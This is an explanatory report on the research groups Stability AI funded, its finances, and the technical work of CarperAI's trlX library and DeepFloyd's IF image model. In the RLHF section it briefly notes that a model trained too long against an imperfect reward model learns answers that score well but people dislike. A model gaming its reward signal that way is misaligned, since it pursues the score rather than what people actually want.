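# The research groups Stability AI funded: CarperAI, DeepFloyd, MedARC and OpenBioML

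## How Stability AI funded outside research groups, and how the funding ended

Stability AI is a London company best known for Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, co-founded the company in 2019 and ran it until March 2024. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Five researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich developed the original version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Three of Stable Diffusion’s original developers reportedly leave Stability AI* (2024). Stability mainly contributed the computers. VentureBeat credits Mostaque with financing a cluster of 4,000 graphics processors and opening it to researchers inside and outside the company.

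In 2022 and 2023 Stability gave computing power to a number of research groups that worked largely in public, and put some of their leaders on its payroll. CarperAI trained language models using human preferences. DeepFloyd worked on text-to-image generation, MedARC on medicine and brain imaging, and OpenBioML on biology.

Why would a research group need a patron like this? An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting those numbers until the model does its job. That takes a great deal of compute, which is the field's word for time on graphics processors (GPUs). The finished product can be surprisingly small. In a late-2022 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, the Stability founder put Stable Diffusion at 890 million parameters in a two-gigabyte file. When anyone can download the parameters, the model is open-weight, whatever the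 licence then allows people to do with it. (Mostaque usually said "open source", which is a looser use of that term than many programmers would accept.)

Stable Diffusion is also a diffusion model. During training, researchers add noise to images and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step.

Once a model like this is public, other people can fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task or behaviour. Fine-tuning costs little compared with training a model from scratch. Mostaque gave the example of a person adapting Stable Diffusion to their own face with ten photographs. A volunteer with a good idea could therefore do a lot with a published model, but needed access to someone else's cluster to train a new one.

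### How the arrangement worked

Mostaque mainly argued that lending out the cluster would give academics faster access to computing power. He told Weights & Biases that they could already apply for time on public supercomputers, but that applications took six to twelve months, far too long for such a fast-moving field. He said many academics left for big technology companies or founded start-ups as a result.

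At first, Stability had little formal procedure for granting compute. Researchers joined one of the online communities it supported, contributed to that community's projects, and asked for compute. Active members were most likely to get it, and Mostaque said a project could receive anything from a single A100 (Nvidia's main data-centre GPU at the time) to 500 of them, "depending on how good your thing is". Recipients did not have to publish their models, although open projects had priority on the first cluster.

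The best account by a recipient of the funding is *Leaving Stability*, a personal retrospective by Paul Scotti. Scotti, a neuroscientist, moved to Princeton in 2022 and wanted to use brain scans to reconstruct what a person was looking at. To get better at deep learning, Scotti joined the LAION server on Discord, a group-chat platform, and found a channel where people were already working on the same problem.

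The team met weekly, posted updates in the chat between meetings, and kept all its code in a public GitHub repository. Strangers occasionally joined and contributed, and one of them, Atmadeep Banerjee, did enough to become joint first author of the resulting paper on the MindEye system. After a few months, Stability hired Tanishq Abraham, who had welcomed Scotti into the group, as a research director. Abraham opened a Discord server called MedARC for medical AI projects. Stability then offered Scotti a full-time job leading the same research for more money than a postdoc paid, and the volunteers moved to MedARC and continued the work.

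MedARC's *Stability HPC Cluster User Guide*, written for people Stability did not employ, describes how volunteers used the cluster. Each volunteer logged in through a separate entry point for outside teams and set up a personal workspace inside a folder that the whole project shared. Personal files in the shared area had to stay under 500 gigabytes. Large downloads went into a common store so that twenty people would not each download their own copy of Stable Diffusion. Scotti thought the common setup mattered a great deal because anyone on the team could train a model, or rerun an experiment with one component removed, on the same machines and data as everyone else.

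MedARC came late to this work. EleutherAI, a group of mostly self-taught programmers and hobbyists, had formed in July 2020 to build a public replication of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, according to *EleutherAI* (2022). LAION assembled public collections of captioned images, the largest with more than five billion image-caption pairs, and Stable Diffusion was trained on about two billion images.

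In late 2022, Mostaque also said Stability would set aside 10% of its revenue from running open models. Half would go to the models' developers and half to a research fund, with affiliated developers voting on how to spend it. He planned to fund 100 PhD students within a year, up from "a handful", and to have an independent board choose them. The company was in serious financial trouble by late 2023.

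### The size of the cluster, and its cost

Mostaque said the cluster originally had 4,000 A100s. The Decoder's *Stability AI invests in artificial intelligence for biomedicine* put the number at more than 5,000. Mostaque guessed that the cluster would rank in the top ten of the public supercomputer list, while the company's profile on a competition website, AIcrowd's *Stability AI*, called it the fifth-largest supercomputer in the world. Such rankings deserve some suspicion. Mostaque based his on a comparison of GPU counts with machines on a public list, and he conceded that larger private clusters existed.

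An article on the Stability AI website about the company's 2022 fundraising cites a Business Insider report that operations and cloud computing had already cost more than $50 million. The company expected to spend $99 million on compute alone in 2023.

It is unclear how much of that went to outsiders. The MedARC guide describes the section for outside teams as "116 40GB A100 8x gpus", which probably means 116 machines with eight GPUs each, or 928 GPUs. If so, the section equaled roughly a fifth of the cluster as people described it in 2022, a large gift from a company with very little revenue.

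Mostaque expected film studios and other media companies to pay Stability to build models on their archives. This income would fund everything else, as advertising funds the research labs of Google and Meta. He did not claim that each group would make money, and said of OpenBioML that there was "no business logic to it at the moment". But he expected the communities to save Stability money eventually. He thought that if governments and other donors took over supplying compute, open models would keep appearing and Stability could build services on these models without paying for them.

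### How independent were the groups?

Mostaque spoke of communities "spinning out into independent foundations", and people at the time described the groups, especially CarperAI, in ways that are hard to reconcile. In October 2022, TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* placed CarperAI inside EleutherAI. Habib, who ran one of CarperAI's partners on the project TechTarget was reporting, described CarperAI as "a Stability AI company" and a subsidiary in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. *Navigating the open source AI landscape* describes it as a spinoff independent of EleutherAI. Mostaque referred to CarperAI as "our" lab.

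It seems more useful to ask who paid each group's people, who controlled the computers and who published the results than to rely on how the group was labelled.

Stability employed Abraham and Scotti and offered pay, benefits and equity to staff in some of the communities, but the volunteers who worked with them had no contract with the company. OpenBioML's staffing gave it the strongest claim to independence. Luca Pinello, a pathology professor at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, led its DNA project, and researchers at University College London, Harvard and Stockholm led its work on protein folding, as The Decoder reported. DeepFloyd had the weakest claim, since Stability presented it as its own lab.

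The groups had the most freedom in publishing. They worked in public repositories, so anyone could copy the code and continue the work without Stability's permission. Even Stability's own researchers had contracts that let them release whatever they created unless both sides had agreed otherwise.

Stability rented the cluster from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a deal Amazon publicized in *Stability AI selects AWS as its preferred cloud provider* (2022), and decided who could log in. In an interview for Weights & Biases, Mostaque told Lukas Biewald that a community with a deep disagreement could split, with each side taking a copy of the work. Biewald replied that the side that left would still have to ask Stability for compute. Mostaque agreed completely. He said that Stability had "a lot of control over GPU access", that no single company should have that control, and that the groups should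 find their own compute.

EleutherAI partly did that. In March 2023 it became a non-profit institute, and its funders included Stability, Hugging Face, Canva, Lambda Labs and the investor Nat Friedman. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff. A group with no other source of compute could choose its own research, but it depended on Stability to survive and could run large experiments only while Stability paid Amazon.

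### The money runs out

Stability had trouble paying Amazon almost from the start. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) cites a former employee who recalled a backlog of unpaid AWS bills in 2022. The company cleared it only after two investment firms, Coatue and Lightspeed, led a $101 million funding round that September, which valued Stability at $1 billion.

A year later most of the money was gone. An internal forecast from October 2023, which Forbes obtained and The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* summarised, showed the following for the year:

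| Item, 2023 forecast | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute | $99 million |
| Staff | $54 million |
| Income | $11 million |
| Cash left | under $4 million |

The company had stopped paying some of its bills by then. It had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million for August when it fell due, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS*, and it owed smaller sums to Google Cloud and the data-centre company CoreWeave. The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell* puts its total debt to cloud providers at about $100 million. Fortune (2023) reported a lower rate of spending, roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll, which may be because the company wasn't paying some of its suppliers.

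Stability's proposed remedy was to sell GPU time, which it had been giving away to volunteers. It told investors that it would resell compute to other companies, and forecast that this would bring in $139 million in 2024, about 98% of its revenue.

On October 24, 2023, the investor Coatue wrote to Stability's leadership to demand that Mostaque step down and that the company look for a buyer. Mostaque held a majority of the votes, so Coatue could not force him out. Senior people kept leaving, including a chief technology officer, the general counsel and the vice presidents responsible for research and development, engineering and applied machine learning. Three of the five original developers of Stable Diffusion (Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz) had also left, according to reports in March 2024.

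Mostaque himself resigned days later, on Friday, March 22 (PYMNTS, *Stability AI CEO Resigns and Calls for ‘Transparent’ AI Governance*). He also left the board, and executives Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte became interim co-CEOs. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) links his departure to quarrels with investors and the loss of senior staff. Mostaque said that the decision was his and that he wanted to work against the concentration of power in AI, which is compatible with that account. He also admitted that Stability had not focused on revenue until late 2023, but pointed out that OpenAI had had seven years and over a billion dollars to reach its position.

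Stability AI survived and now sells access to image, video, audio and 3D models, either through its own service or under a licence that lets customers run them on their own machines. According to Sacra's *Stability AI*, developers can still start with free downloads, and the company makes its money by charging for convenience and for features for large companies.

### The end of the external cluster

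The outside teams lost access to the cluster at some point in this period, but the exact date is unclear. Another version of the volunteers' instructions, Stability AI's *MedARC x Stability HPC Guide*, has a notice that the entry point for outsiders had become internal, and that nobody new could join until Stability changed the cluster to support external research. Neither version is dated. Scotti writes only that the external cluster "was eventually shut down". That essay mentions a paper at a 2024 conference, so it dates from that year or later.

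Scotti's retrospective is warm, even though Scotti had just lost a lab. It begins well before Stability, in 2017, when Scotti was a PhD student in Ohio. Scotti felt isolated and noticed that academic work spread slowly, because researchers shared it only at occasional conferences or in finished papers that might appear years later. Scotti's first response was OnNeuro, an online journal club that grew into live-streamed lectures. The Discord projects went much further by letting strangers join the research while it was going on. Scotti reports learning far more that way than a postdoc working alone would have. The work also passed peer review at two major machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS accepted the first MindEye paper as a spotlight in 2023, and ICML accepted the sequel.

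One successful project isn't enough to tell whether the openness or the free GPUs made the difference, because a closed lab with the same machines and salaries might have done well too. Scotti's account suggests that the openness depended on the GPUs, since volunteers without a cluster could have discussed experiments of this size but not run them. A former employee gave some support to the view that the spending did good. OSnews quotes them telling Forbes that Stability may not have profited from its models but that "the broader ecosystem benefitted in a huge, huge way".

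In hindsight Scotti found the arrangement "a bit too good to be true". The projects brought in no revenue, and a for-profit start-up could not be expected to fund them indefinitely. In a footnote Scotti doesn't blame Stability for the closure, calling it sad but perhaps the right move for the business. That view is reasonable given the unpaid bills. Scotti still thinks fully open research could reach its potential with the right support, and resigned after more than a year as Stability's Head of NeuroAI to look for new ways to do such research.

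## CarperAI and the trlX library for learning from human feedback

CarperAI is best known for trlX, a free software library for training language models on human preferences. In autumn 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were already using the underlying method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT later made famous. According to CarperAI, trlX was the first public implementation that could handle models with billions of parameters.

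Louis Castricato, a PhD student at Brown University who led CarperAI, described its origins in a 2024 interview, Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*. He had tried reinforcement learning on text in 2021 without success, partly for lack of software. Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and publishes software for them, had written a library called TRL, but it was full of bugs and nobody was maintaining it. Castricato and Alex Havrilla, a researcher at Georgia Tech, copied it, intending only to add support for DeepSpeed, which spreads training over many GPUs, and then merge their changes back into TRL.

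They ended up rewriting the whole library. Engineers at a company or lab would want something quite different from TRL, so the two designed trlX around EleutherAI's cluster and set up CarperAI to develop it. Stability took in the group soon afterwards. The public repository dates from October 3, 2022, and CarperAI still thanks von Werra for the original inspiration on its front page, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*. He is also listed first among the 29 contributors to the February 2023 release, *CarperAI/trlx* (von Werra, Tow and colleagues, 2023), several of whom appear only under screen names.

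### How RLHF works

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and researchers use their choices to train a reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it produces a single score instead of text. Training minimises

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

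where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes answers more likely if they scored higher than another component, the value function, predicted, and less likely if they scored lower. PPO also removes the benefit of changing the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) beyond a set limit in a single update, commonly 20% in either direction, so that one unusual batch does little damage.

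The goal is not simply the highest score. PPO in this setting maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is than under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily the model is penalized for diverging from the reference. CarperAI used 0.005 in its main experiments, so an answer of 100 tokens, each 10% likelier than under the reference model, would lose about 0.05 points.

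This penalty matters because reward models make mistakes. CarperAI's best reward model for helpfulness matched the human choice 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that trains against it for long enough will learn to produce answers that score well but that people don't like.

trlX also offered a different algorithm, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). ILQL is offline, which means that the model generates nothing during training and learns from a fixed collection of answers with rewards attached. It trains extra outputs that estimate the eventual reward of choosing each possible next token. When the finished model writes, these estimates shift its probabilities towards the more promising tokens.

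CarperAI gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. This worked better than using scores from the reward model, probably because the fixed rewards always matched the human choice, while the reward model sometimes ranked a pair the wrong way round. With fixed rewards, ILQL also needed no reward model.

### Making PPO affordable

PPO's main problem is that it needs a lot of memory and time. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that presented the library at the EMNLP conference, points out that the user must keep the model in training, the reference model and a reward model of similar size in memory at once. Generating the answers is also slow and can take up to ten times as long as updating the model.

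trlX reduced the memory with a design called Hydra. The researcher freezes the lower layers of the model. Since those layers never change, they are identical in the trained model and the reference model, and one copy can serve both. Only the upper layers need two versions.

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, puts the memory saving at 44%. It assumes that each trained parameter takes 16 bytes, for the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's records, and that each frozen parameter takes 2. A model with 6.9 billion parameters then needs about 110 GB and its reference copy another 14 GB, for a total of 124 GB. If half the layers are frozen and shared, the trained half needs 55 GB, the shared half 7 GB and the reference version of the upper half 7 GB, for a total of 69 GB. The estimate leaves out the reward model and the activations, which are the intermediate results that the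 GPUs hold during each step.

Havrilla and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters on a simple task, writing text with a positive sentiment. They could freeze about half the layers before the best achievable reward fell. For the larger models, this saved nearly 50% of the memory.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) goes further by leaving a large matrix of weights unchanged and training two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, but at rank 1, the smallest setting, the two thin matrices have only 8,192 between them. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA trained 0.03% of the model and cut memory use to a third. Rank 1 was enough to reach the maximum reward on the sentiment task, but that task is easy, and harder ones may need a higher rank.

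For models too big for these methods, trlX could split the work over many machines by dividing single layers between GPUs, placing different layers on different GPUs, or dividing up long texts. Havrilla and colleagues say they trained models of up to 70 billion parameters this way, but their human evaluations covered only models of up to 20 billion.

### What the tests showed

Havrilla and colleagues tried to reproduce two well-known results with public data. One was OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, with about 130,000 posts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 92,500 comparisons for training the reward model. The other was Anthropic's work on a helpful assistant. They used open models from EleutherAI and asked people to choose between each tuned model's output and the output of an SFT model of the same size.

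People preferred the summaries from the PPO models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters more than 70% of the time. On helpfulness, PPO won at least 60% of the comparisons at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. The SFT model scored slightly higher than PPO on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, so ROUGE alone would not have shown the improvement in summaries.

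These win rates are good evidence that trlX worked, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim to have matched the original results, because the baselines were different. OpenAI, for example, measured its summaries' win rate against summaries written by humans. Beating an SFT model of the same size shows what reinforcement learning added, but a small model can do that and still give poor answers.

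ILQL came close to PPO on summaries and won at least 60% of the helpfulness comparisons, using what Havrilla and colleagues call a small fraction of the compute. Its summaries were noticeably shorter, but people often preferred them to the SFT model's because they covered the key points better. LoRA reduced the compute further. Ordinary ILQL training of a 20-billion-parameter model took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs, or about 83 GPU-hours, to reach its best reward. Training only the last eight layers with LoRA reached almost the same reward in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7.5 GPU-hours. Havrilla and colleagues still concluded that offline methods did not quite equal PPO.

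PPO needed more care, because the model overfitted to the reward model if training ran too long or the penalty for drifting was too weak. The team had to use large batches and stop early. Castricato told Interconnects that good early stopping was the main difference between a good PPO library and a bad one. His recipe was to launch about 300 runs and kill 99% of them, often after three or four updates, which a volunteer with one GPU can't do.

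The paper also compares the speed of PPO in trlX with that of DeepSpeed-Chat, a rival library that came out in 2023:

| Model size | DeepSpeed-Chat, samples per second per GPU | trlX, samples per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 30 billion | 0.14 (LoRA) | 0.12 (all parameters) |
| 66 billion | 0.076 (LoRA) | 0.043 (half the parameters) |

trlX was 5% to 7% slower at the two smaller sizes, where the methods match. The larger comparisons say little about the software, because DeepSpeed-Chat was training far fewer parameters.

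### Does supervised fine-tuning do the damage?

Models often get worse at standard tests after training on human preferences, an effect that researchers call the alignment tax. Havrilla and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes most of it. To check, they applied proximal policy optimization (PPO) to some original models without SFT, but this worked only at the two largest sizes.

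The table shows scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the plain average over all six tests in the paper. The averages were calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Training | LAMBADA, 6.9B | Six tests, 6.9B | LAMBADA, 20B | Six tests, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.41 | 0.720 | 0.48 |
| SFT | 0.398 | 0.33 | 0.505 | 0.38 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.409 | 0.34 | 0.529 | 0.38 |
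| PPO alone | 0.605 | 0.42 | 0.618 | 0.47 |
| ILQL | 0.557 | 0.40 | 0.709 | 0.48 |

The averages support the claim. SFT lowered the 20-billion-parameter model's average by about ten points, while PPO alone lowered it by fewer than two. But PPO alone also lowered that model's LAMBADA score from 0.72 to 0.618, nearly half the drop that SFT caused, so the paper's remark that pure reinforcement learning has a negligible effect is too strong.

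The results also don't cleanly compare SFT with reinforcement learning, because the PPO runs used a much lower learning rate, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and only eight trainable layers. SFT had neither the penalty nor the frozen layers, and it might have done less harm with a lower learning rate or similar constraints. Some of the loss may also come from the format of the answers. The 20-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.259 to 0.041 after SFT, but a model that has learned to chat may answer correctly without using the short form that the test expects.

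### The model that CarperAI planned

In October 2022 CarperAI announced that it planned to train and release an open language model that would follow human instructions, as OpenAI's InstructGPT did. InstructGPT was available only through OpenAI's service, and CarperAI wanted to do for such models what Stable Diffusion had done for image generation. EleutherAI and a start-up called Multi would help train the model, Scale AI and Humanloop would collect human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the result.

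Habib said the model would have 70 billion parameters and be trained from scratch on Stability's supercomputer with a "chinchilla-optimal" dataset. The term refers to DeepMind's finding that a model should be trained on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens in this case. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training would have taken around 1.3 million GPU hours, assuming A100s at 40% of their peak speed. Stability's 4,000 GPUs could have done it in about two weeks if they had run nothing else.

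StableVicuna-13B, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, came out in April 2023. CarperAI built it from Vicuna, a chatbot that academic researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model. Duy Phung of CarperAI trained Vicuna further, using all three stages of RLHF.

Stability AI listed StableVicuna's training data in its announcement. For SFT, Phung used 161,443 messages from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, along with 437,605 prompts and responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52,000 examples from another OpenAI model. Much of the SFT data was therefore the output of closed models. The reward model learned from 7,213 OpenAssistant preferences, 160,800 human labels from Anthropic and 348,718 preferences that Stanford researchers had gathered across 18 subject areas. The remaining training used PPO in trlX.

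Stability called StableVicuna the first large-scale open-source RLHF chatbot. "Open source" was a generous description, because Meta restricted access to LLaMA and CarperAI therefore published only the differences between its parameters and Meta's. Users had to apply to Meta for the original parameters and add the two together. CarperAI's licence, set out in its *StableVicuna-13B*, forbade commercial use of the differences, as Meta's licence did for LLaMA. CarperAI also acknowledged that it had not studied how the fine-tuning affected toxic output. The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* adds that nobody had disclosed LLaMA's training data and that CarperAI had not published the training code. The second criticism is a little harsh, since the PPO code was publicly available in trlX, but outsiders would still have had to reconstruct the full procedure.

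Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (July 2023) mentioned CarperAI again. Stable Beluga 2 had the planned 70 billion parameters and briefly led Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open models. But it too started from a Meta model, Llama 2. Its fine-tuning was supervised, on 600,000 synthetic examples, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its licence was non-commercial.

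The planned model almost certainly never came out. In June 2026 CarperAI had 14 models on its Hugging Face page. The ten most recently updated include StableVicuna, summarisation models and several models for editing code, and none of the ten has more than 13 billion parameters. The other four were last updated in 2022, within about two months of the announcement.

In his interview, Castricato doesn't directly explain why, but he describes how hard PPO became above 20 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model took about 100 GPUs. The team had to train the value function separately before it could start on the model. It also used different software to generate answers and to train the model, so it had to copy the new weights across quickly after every update, and Castricato didn't think they ever found an effective way to do so. He recalled that at one point around 80% of the processing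 time went on CPU work while the GPUs waited.

Castricato had built trlX for companies with a thousand GPUs and their own engineers. Interest in the library surged after ChatGPT came out, but it came from other users, and he found himself answering bloggers who wanted help with models of 400 million parameters.

### After CarperAI

Castricato left Stability in the summer of 2023 and went back to EleutherAI, saying he missed being an engineer. He then founded SynthLabs with Nathan Lile. The company grew out of their work at EleutherAI and develops methods for aligning models. Microsoft's venture fund co-led its first funding round in March 2024, according to McNulty (2024) in *Founders Feature*.

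Castricato has since stopped working on language models. In 2025 he started Overworld, a small Rhode Island company that generates video-game worlds that respond to the player, and he gave up his doctorate. Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) quotes his reason for the change: "We basically have passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research."

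trlX stopped at about the time its paper appeared. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, dates the last change to the code to January 8, 2024, a month after the conference. The repository is still public under a permissive licence, with more than 4,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and around 100 unresolved issues.

By then the field was moving away from the kind of training trlX had made possible. In 2023 many people switched to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no reward model and no generation during training. Castricato believes ILQL could have had DPO's success if it had come out a week after ChatGPT. That seems doubtful, because ILQL's extra outputs require special software even to run the finished model, while DPO is barely harder than ordinary fine-tuning. Castricato grants that DPO's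 simplicity was part of its appeal.

Reinforcement learning returned in a form that needs less computation, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value function. *Relax* (2026) explains that when an answer is clearly right or wrong, developers can also replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as running a program's tests.

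TRL, the library that Castricato had found abandoned, has done far better than its offshoot trlX. Hugging Face revived it and released version 1.0 in March 2026. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), it now covers more than 75 training methods and gets about 3 million downloads a month, compared with about 100,000 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. Download counts overstate TRL's popularity, because other popular tools install it automatically. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, found that verl led in GitHub stars in October 2026, with 23,926 to TRL's 19,551 and OpenRLHF's 10,097. verl is also the stronger choice for very large models, and Hugging Face's own comparison lists verl runs at 671 billion parameters. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names verl, OpenRLHF and a library called slime as representative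 of what researchers and companies now use.

trlX is missing from Pan's list of reinforcement-learning frameworks with at least 2,000 stars, although it has more than twice that many. It does still turn up among the "commonly used frameworks" in an April 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), more than two years after anyone last changed its code.

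## DeepFloyd and the IF image model

CarperAI never released the large model it had planned, but DeepFloyd, Stability's text-to-image lab, finished one, an image generator called IF. It came out in late April 2023, the same month as StableVicuna. IF followed the design of Imagen, which Google had described in May 2022 but not released.

The project's front page, which Ecosyste.ms copied in October 2024, lists six creators: Alex Shonenkov, Misha Konstantinov, Daria Bakshandaeva, Christoph Schuhmann, Ksenia Ivanova and Nadiia Klokova. Schuhmann came from LAION, the group behind most of the training data. Shonenkov had worked on ruDALL-E, a 2021 image generator that took prompts in Russian, and Ecosyste.ms credits him with most of the recorded changes to its code. The mid-sized version of IF's first stage was trained on 160 of Stability's A100s, about 4% of the original cluster.

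*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) explains why Google kept Imagen private. The researchers worried about harassment and misinformation, and their own checks found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin. An audit of one of its training datasets, LAION-400M, had found pornography and racist slurs. DeepFloyd trained IF on a larger LAION collection and published the model.

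### From a prompt to a picture

One of DeepFloyd's example prompts is for a photo of a kangaroo in an orange hoodie and blue sunglasses, standing in front of the Eiffel Tower with a sign that says "very deep learning".

The prompt first goes through T5-XXL, a Google language model whose text encoder has 4.6 billion parameters. The encoder turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. DeepFloyd kept T5-XXL frozen while training IF.

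The base model then starts from a grid of random noise, 64 by 64 pixels, and removes the noise over about 100 steps. At each step, a mechanism called cross-attention lets the model update each region of the picture using the tokens most relevant to it. For example, it can use "orange" for the patch that will become the hoodie and the words in quotation marks for the patch that will become the sign. DeepFloyd trained base models with 400 million, 900 million and 4.3 billion parameters.

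To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two:

estimate used = w × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) × (estimate without prompt)

At w = 1 the second term disappears. DeepFloyd's example sets w to 7, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The model can do this because DeepFloyd blanked out a random 10% of the captions during training. Saharia and colleagues found that a high w improves the match with the prompt but can make colours garish and unnatural.

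A second diffusion model enlarges the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, and a third enlarges it to 1024 by 1024, each multiplying the number of pixels by 16. Both models use the encoded prompt, so they can add detail that fits it. In Imagen's version, the researchers added noise to the small pictures during training and gave the enlarging model the noise level as an input. The model therefore learned to repair mistakes from the previous stage instead of magnifying them.

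IF uses cascaded pixel diffusion. Stable Diffusion instead works on a compressed representation, called a latent, in which a few numbers stand for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. A separate decoder turns the finished latent into a picture in one pass.

The most time-consuming part of IF's design comes after the base model, when IF runs two more diffusion processes on much larger grids, with about 50 and 75 steps in DeepFloyd's example. The base model works on a 64-by-64 colour picture, which has 12,288 numbers, fewer than the 16,384 in Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512-by-512 picture.

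IF also needs far more memory than Stable Diffusion. At two bytes per parameter, T5-XXL's encoder takes about 9 GB and the largest base model almost as much, while all of Stable Diffusion fitted in a 2 GB file. DeepFloyd recommended a GPU with 16 GB of memory for 256-pixel images and 24 GB for 1024-pixel images, and its sample code kept T5-XXL in the computer's RAM. Hugging Face's software reduced the GPU requirement to 14 GB by moving idle parts of the model off the GPU. According to a guide from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, IF requires a 27 GB download and at least 32 GB of RAM.

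### What the large text encoder adds

Stable Diffusion's original text encoder came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The names of the main objects are often enough to pick out the right caption, so this training does little to teach CLIP which object is on top of which. T5 was trained on much more text, and no pictures, by filling in missing passages, which depends heavily on word order and how words relate to one another.

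Saharia and colleagues tested both encoders in Imagen. On COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs, the two performed about equally well on automatic measures. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts covering things such as spatial relations, numbers of objects and written words, human raters preferred T5-XXL in all 11 categories. Enlarging the text encoder also improved Imagen more than enlarging the network that draws the picture.

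### The FID score

DeepFloyd's main evidence for IF's quality was its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An older image-recognition network, Inception, converts every picture into a list of 2,048 features. The score is then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices (how much the features vary, and vary together), and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better, and a model that draws excellent pictures with too little variety still gets a poor score.

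The usual test generates pictures from 30,000 COCO captions. IF and Imagen both took it without having trained on COCO:

| Model | Parameters in the base model | FID |
|---|---|---|
| IF, small | 400 million | 8.86 |
| IF, medium | 900 million | 8.06 |
| Imagen | 2 billion | 7.27 |
| IF, large | 4.3 billion | 6.66 |

IF's FID score of 6.66 (lower is better) beat Imagen's score and the 10.39 of OpenAI's DALL-E 2. But Imagen's score is about what the three IF models' scores would predict for an IF model of Imagen's size, which suggests that DeepFloyd won with a bigger base model rather than a better design. The largest IF model wasn't trained longer than the smaller ones. Going by the published batch sizes and step counts, it processed about 7.4 billion images (counting repeats), compared with 9.6 billion for the medium model.

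FID doesn't check whether a picture matches its caption, so a model could draw a convincing kangaroo with gibberish on its sign and its score would barely worsen. The two text encoders had nearly the same FID on COCO, for example, but people distinguished between them. Saharia and colleagues also calculated Imagen's score with w at 1.35, far below the 7 in DeepFloyd's example, and at 256 by 256 pixels, so the score doesn't reflect the final enlargement.

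The Imagen paper reports a test in which people chose between Imagen's pictures and real photographs. Raters found Imagen's picture more realistic 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. DeepFloyd promised a research paper but doesn't seem to have published one, so IF has no comparable result.

### Could it write?

Stability AI said that IF generated "coherent and clear text", which few image models could do at the time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new AI tools, tried it on April 28, 2023. In *IF by DeepFloyd Lab*, Willison (2023) reported that he asked for a raccoon holding a sign that said "I will eat your trash", and that IF didn't quite get the words right.

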